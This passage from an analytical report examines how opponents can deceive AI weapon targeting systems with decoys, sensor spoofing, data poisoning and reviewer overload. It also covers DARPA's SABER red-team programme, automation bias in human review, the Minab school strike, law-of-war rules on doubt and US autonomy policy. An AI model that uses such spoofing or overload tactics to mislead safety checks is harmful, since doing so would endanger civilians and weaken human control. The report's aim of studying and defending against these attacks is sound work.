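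Second, retraining works only if some difference remains for the software to learn. In the RAND radar test, the vehicles were still visible under the added reflections, so accuracy recovered almost completely. A better decoy leaves less to distinguish it from a tank. A recogniser trained to reject it may then start to reject real tanks too, which would help the opponent conceal them. Training a system to reject one model of dummy also does little to prepare it for the next model.

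Adaptation will probably get faster on both sides. According to Haun, the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days in Kosovo. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists faster adaptation among the trends changing military deception. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a main task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations.

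### What military tests may add

DARPA's SABER programme could supply some of the missing evidence. It is building a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to attack AI-controlled ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. Researchers have usually tested such attacks in simulation or under tight control. *SABER*, the programme's public page, says that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The page gives the programme's aims but no results. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a DARPA statement that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack.

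The design is well suited to studying cross-checking. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asks whether, on ground vehicles with cameras and lidar or drones with ordinary and thermal cameras, defeating one sensor would be enough. DARPA answers that the red team will need to consider effects on several sensors. Each exercise lasts at least a week. The red team will know anything from everything to almost nothing about its target, so the results could show how much secrecy helps protect a system. DARPA will consider the computing power an attack uses when it measures effectiveness. It also plans to test attacks that corrupt training data, which matters for any defence that relies on retraining.

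The programme assesses vulnerabilities and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns. Bastian's examples in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* are vehicles that evacuate casualties and carry supplies. An attack that makes a truck lose its way would be a success for the red team but would not show whether a dummy tank can pass a check of heat, outline and surroundings.

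The public may also learn little from the exercises, since participants need a secret-level clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. SIGNAL Media describes a schedule of about two years, with nine months of exercises on ground vehicles followed by a similar stage with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so its work could continue into 2028.

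## When indicators disagree: holding fire, human review and legal doubt

Tests like DARPA's may eventually show how often a cross-check detects a deception, but the weapon still has to respond when its indicators disagree. It can hold fire, observe the object again, rely on the channel with the better record, or refer the decision to a person. An opponent who can predict the response can cause disagreement on purpose.

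Indicators also disagree often without deception. In the earlier example, three independent indicators each matched 90% of tanks and 10% of other objects. They give a mixed result for 27% of tanks and 27% of other objects, so knowing only that the result is mixed doesn't help tell whether the object is a tank. The number of matches does help, because two matches out of three have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of a tank, while one match has a ratio of 1/9. To tell whether a mixed result suggests interference, engineers would also need to know how often ordinary objects produce the same pattern.

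### Holding fire

Holding fire is the most cautious response for a weapon that attacks ground targets near civilians. A parked tank may still be there an hour later, but a defensive system has to intercept an incoming missile before it hits.

If every indicator must match before the system fires, an opponent can protect real targets by spoiling just one, which takes less precision than imitating one. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) notes that causing a specific error is technically harder than making a system less accurate.

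In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik describes two further ways an opponent could benefit. The opponent could make a surveillance system report dozens of civilians who are not there, so that an attack would seem likely to cause excessive civilian harm. The opponent could also cause so many errors that the system's owner stops trusting it and withdraws it. A weapon that holds fire whenever its indicators disagree would be especially vulnerable to this second tactic, because it would seem useless even if it never attacked the wrong thing.

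### Looking again

Another observation helps if it changes something the earlier ones had in common, such as the viewing angle or the time of day. But the system has to count every observation, including those in which the object failed the cross-check. Suppose a decoy passes 20% of the time, and the weapon attacks as soon as the object passes once. If the observations are independent, five attempts raise the decoy's chance of passing to 67%, so looking again makes the weapon easier to deceive.

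The opponent also gains time. A drone that can search for 30 minutes and spends three minutes on each doubtful object can examine only ten of them. Meanwhile, a real tank may leave, and the people below have longer to shoot the drone down.

### Trusting the better channel

Suppose a radar and a camera each classify objects as "tank" or "not a tank". In trials, the radar identified 98% of objects correctly and the camera 90%, with independent errors. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and trusting the radar seems sensible. Now suppose an opponent starts to spoof the radar, but not the camera, in 10% of encounters.

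| | No spoofing | Radar spoofed in 10% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar right overall | 98% | 88% |
| Camera right overall | 90% | 90% |
| Radar right when the two disagree | 84% | 45% |

The radar still seems reliable overall, but it is now wrong in most of the cases where the rule relies on it. The opponent has to spoof only one channel, and the rule then overrides the conflicting reading from the other. The system could keep updating each channel's accuracy record, but only if somebody later finds out which channel was right, and investigators in Kosovo often could not.

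### Asking a person

A person may recognise something that is new to the software. But consulting a person requires a working radio link, which an opponent can jam. If that happens, the weapon has to use one of the other three responses, which its designers need to choose in advance.

An opponent can also overload the reviewers. Suppose four people each need two minutes per case, so together they can handle 120 cases an hour. If 80 cases an hour arise naturally and the opponent adds another 80, either the backlog grows by 40 cases an hour or the reviewers have to cut their time to 90 seconds per case. The added objects only have to be ambiguous enough for the software to refer them to a person, even if they would fail the cross-check.

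Reviewers may also get worse at finding real targets as these become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images. The volunteers missed the tool 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. This was a laboratory task, but it suggests that large numbers of decoys could help conceal real tanks even if reviewers correctly rejected every decoy.

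### When a reviewer is an independent check

A reviewer adds independent evidence only by using information that the software did not use or by interpreting the same information differently. Someone who sees only a fused picture with the label "tank, 0.95" can do neither. Checking the object against the target list used to send the drone there does not add independent evidence either.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have better evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students responded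 correctly only 35% of the time, although other instruments that were always accurate contradicted it.

Professional experience may not prevent this. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator. A false message warned of an engine fire, but the other instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot who responded to the message shut down the engine, and about two thirds of them falsely remembered at least one other sign of fire. An investigator who relied on their memories would have concluded that several indicators had agreed.

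A second person may not help much either. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone.

These experiments are decades old and took place in simulated cockpits, so their error rates may not apply to targeting. In a more recent study closer to the military problem, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. That tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, but the results suggest that training could help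 and that a short introduction might make reviewers overconfident in the system.

A human reviewer can add little without separate information, as a wartime accident shows. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile and received no coded reply identifying it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and because part of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have contradicted the classification. The two indicators seemed to agree, but the missing reply was weak evidence because a friendly aircraft's equipment can fail.

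*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene.

A better procedure would be to show reviewers the separate channels and have them record a judgement before they see the software's label. Any fault in the images would still affect both the reviewers and the software, and a convincing decoy might deceive both. The procedure also takes longer, which makes it easier for an opponent to overload the reviewers.

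### The Minab school strike

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 may have involved checks that relied on the same outdated data, though it is not a known case of spoofing. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children were killed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI.

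If the intelligence was out of date, having more people check the target against the same records would not have revealed the mistake, but a recent image might have. This would resemble Haun's barn in Kosovo, where the evidence correctly showed the tanks' earlier location. The allegation that warnings were ignored implies a different failure, in which somebody had conflicting information but it didn't stop the attack.

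The public evidence does not establish which of these happened. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, but its role in this strike is unclear. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It is also unclear what the people who approved the strike saw, and whether any of them had a source independent of the original target record.

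### Doubt and the law of war

The main treaty rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Article 50** requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- **Article 52** creates a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is doubtful whether they are making an effective contribution to military action.
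- **Article 57** requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

Indicators that disagree do not necessarily create doubt in this legal sense. If an object could be either a tank or a tractor, the driver may be a civilian and the presumptions matter. If it could be either a tank or a dummy, neither possibility is civilian, and bombing a dummy is not in itself unlawful. But the law also prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If only one in ten such objects is a real tank, the expected advantage is arguably much smaller, so civilian harm that might be lawful in an attack on a confirmed tank could be excessive.

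Agreement between indicators does not remove legal doubt if the commander knows that all the matches come from one old image. Taking another look may then be a feasible precaution, particularly if the target isn't about to move or attack.

More than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine, are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, also requires feasible precautions, and the United States accepts such a duty. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained one. Since a revision in 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

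States also disagree about how much doubt is enough. When it ratified the protocol, the United Kingdom declared that Article 50 applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment, and that the article does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The treaty gives no percentage, so setting a confidence threshold at 0.8 does not settle how much doubt the law allows. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, one in five objects with a score of exactly 0.8 would not be a target.

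An autonomous weapon makes it harder to apply the duty to cancel. The law binds people and states, not software, and the person who launched the weapon may never learn that its indicators disagreed. In practice, somebody has to either decide before launch which disagreements will stop the attack or keep a link through which a person can stop it.

### When a deception redirects a weapon

Kwik asks who is responsible if an opponent causes a weapon to attack civilians without taking full control of it. In his fictional example, an army occupies a town and guards it with autonomous guns. Its opponent secretly distributes toy turtles that the guns' software classifies as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of people carrying the toys. The opponent never controlled the guns, and the army did not intend to shoot civilians, so each side could blame the other.

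The *Oslo Manual* (2020), a non-binding statement by an international group of legal experts, addresses a similar problem in hacking. Kwik starts from its treatment of partial control.

| What the opponent does | Who has the attacker's duties |
|---|---|
| Knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at a chosen target | The opponent |
| Intends the weapon to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately | The opponent |
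| Foreseeably makes the weapon indiscriminate without intending it | Apparently still the weapon's owner |

In the last case, the opponent may still be breaching its more general duties to protect civilians. The experts thought it might be impossible to hold either side responsible if the two are contesting control of the weapon.

Kwik proposes a test based on what harm the opponent intended or could foresee. Because the opponent distributed the turtles to kill civilians, distributing them was itself an attack, carried out through someone else's guns, and therefore unlawful. Decoys and camouflage, by contrast, are generally lawful ruses, and if one causes a weapon to hit a house, the strike is normally still the attack of the weapon's owner. But Kwik argues that an opponent may not use a deception that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

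Intent is hard to prove, and an opponent may not know why a deception works. For example, soldiers might discover that a pattern stops a weapon from attacking them without knowing that it makes the software classify them as Red Cross staff. Pretending to have protected status in order to betray an enemy's trust can be perfidy, which the law prohibits. Kwik's Lieber Institute article leaves open whether a deception that misleads only a machine can be perfidy.

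Even if the opponent is primarily responsible, the weapon's owner must still monitor the weapon, intervene when unexpected dangers to civilians arise, and make it resilient to such deceptions. Under the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. Kwik adds that commanders may generally trust their military's review of a weapon but must stay alert to signs in the field that someone is interfering with it. A sudden rise in disagreements between channels could be such a sign. If the owner records these disagreements but ignores them, it will have a harder time arguing that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

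### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work against adaptive opponents who use "realistic and practicable countermeasures". It explicitly counts errors caused by spoofing and decoys as failures, and requires AI in weapons to be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, though that resilience requirement does not mention decoys.

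Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. A weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures it is likely to face become substantially different from those covered by its approval. Certain weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks, are exempt from senior review but still need testing.

The directive does not require multiple sensors or a cross-check, or set a maximum success rate for spoofing attacks. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits, it must stop or seek operator input. Designers could make agreement between channels one of those limits. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

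The wording on countermeasures is more specific than in the Department of Defense's earlier version, which referred only to "adaptive adversaries". But the policy's standard for testing and training became weaker. Scharre (2023), a specialist in autonomous weapons, points out that the earlier text required them to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the current one requires them to provide sufficient confidence.

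A newer version may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days in June, but no new text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. This definition is closer to reliability in bad weather than to resistance against an opponent who looks for the worst case, although the memorandum separately calls for work on AI security and standard testing methods.

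According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The deputy secretary can waive senior review for urgent military need, but Congress must be told of any waiver.

It is less clear how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. The directive takes its definition of robust AI from a separate strategy for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings on that strategy by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Pentagon office responsible for the strategy had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that weapons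 projects do not always follow the guidelines closely. The projects the auditors surveyed included ones for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. These findings raise doubts about oversight, but they do not show how well any particular weapon resists spoofing.
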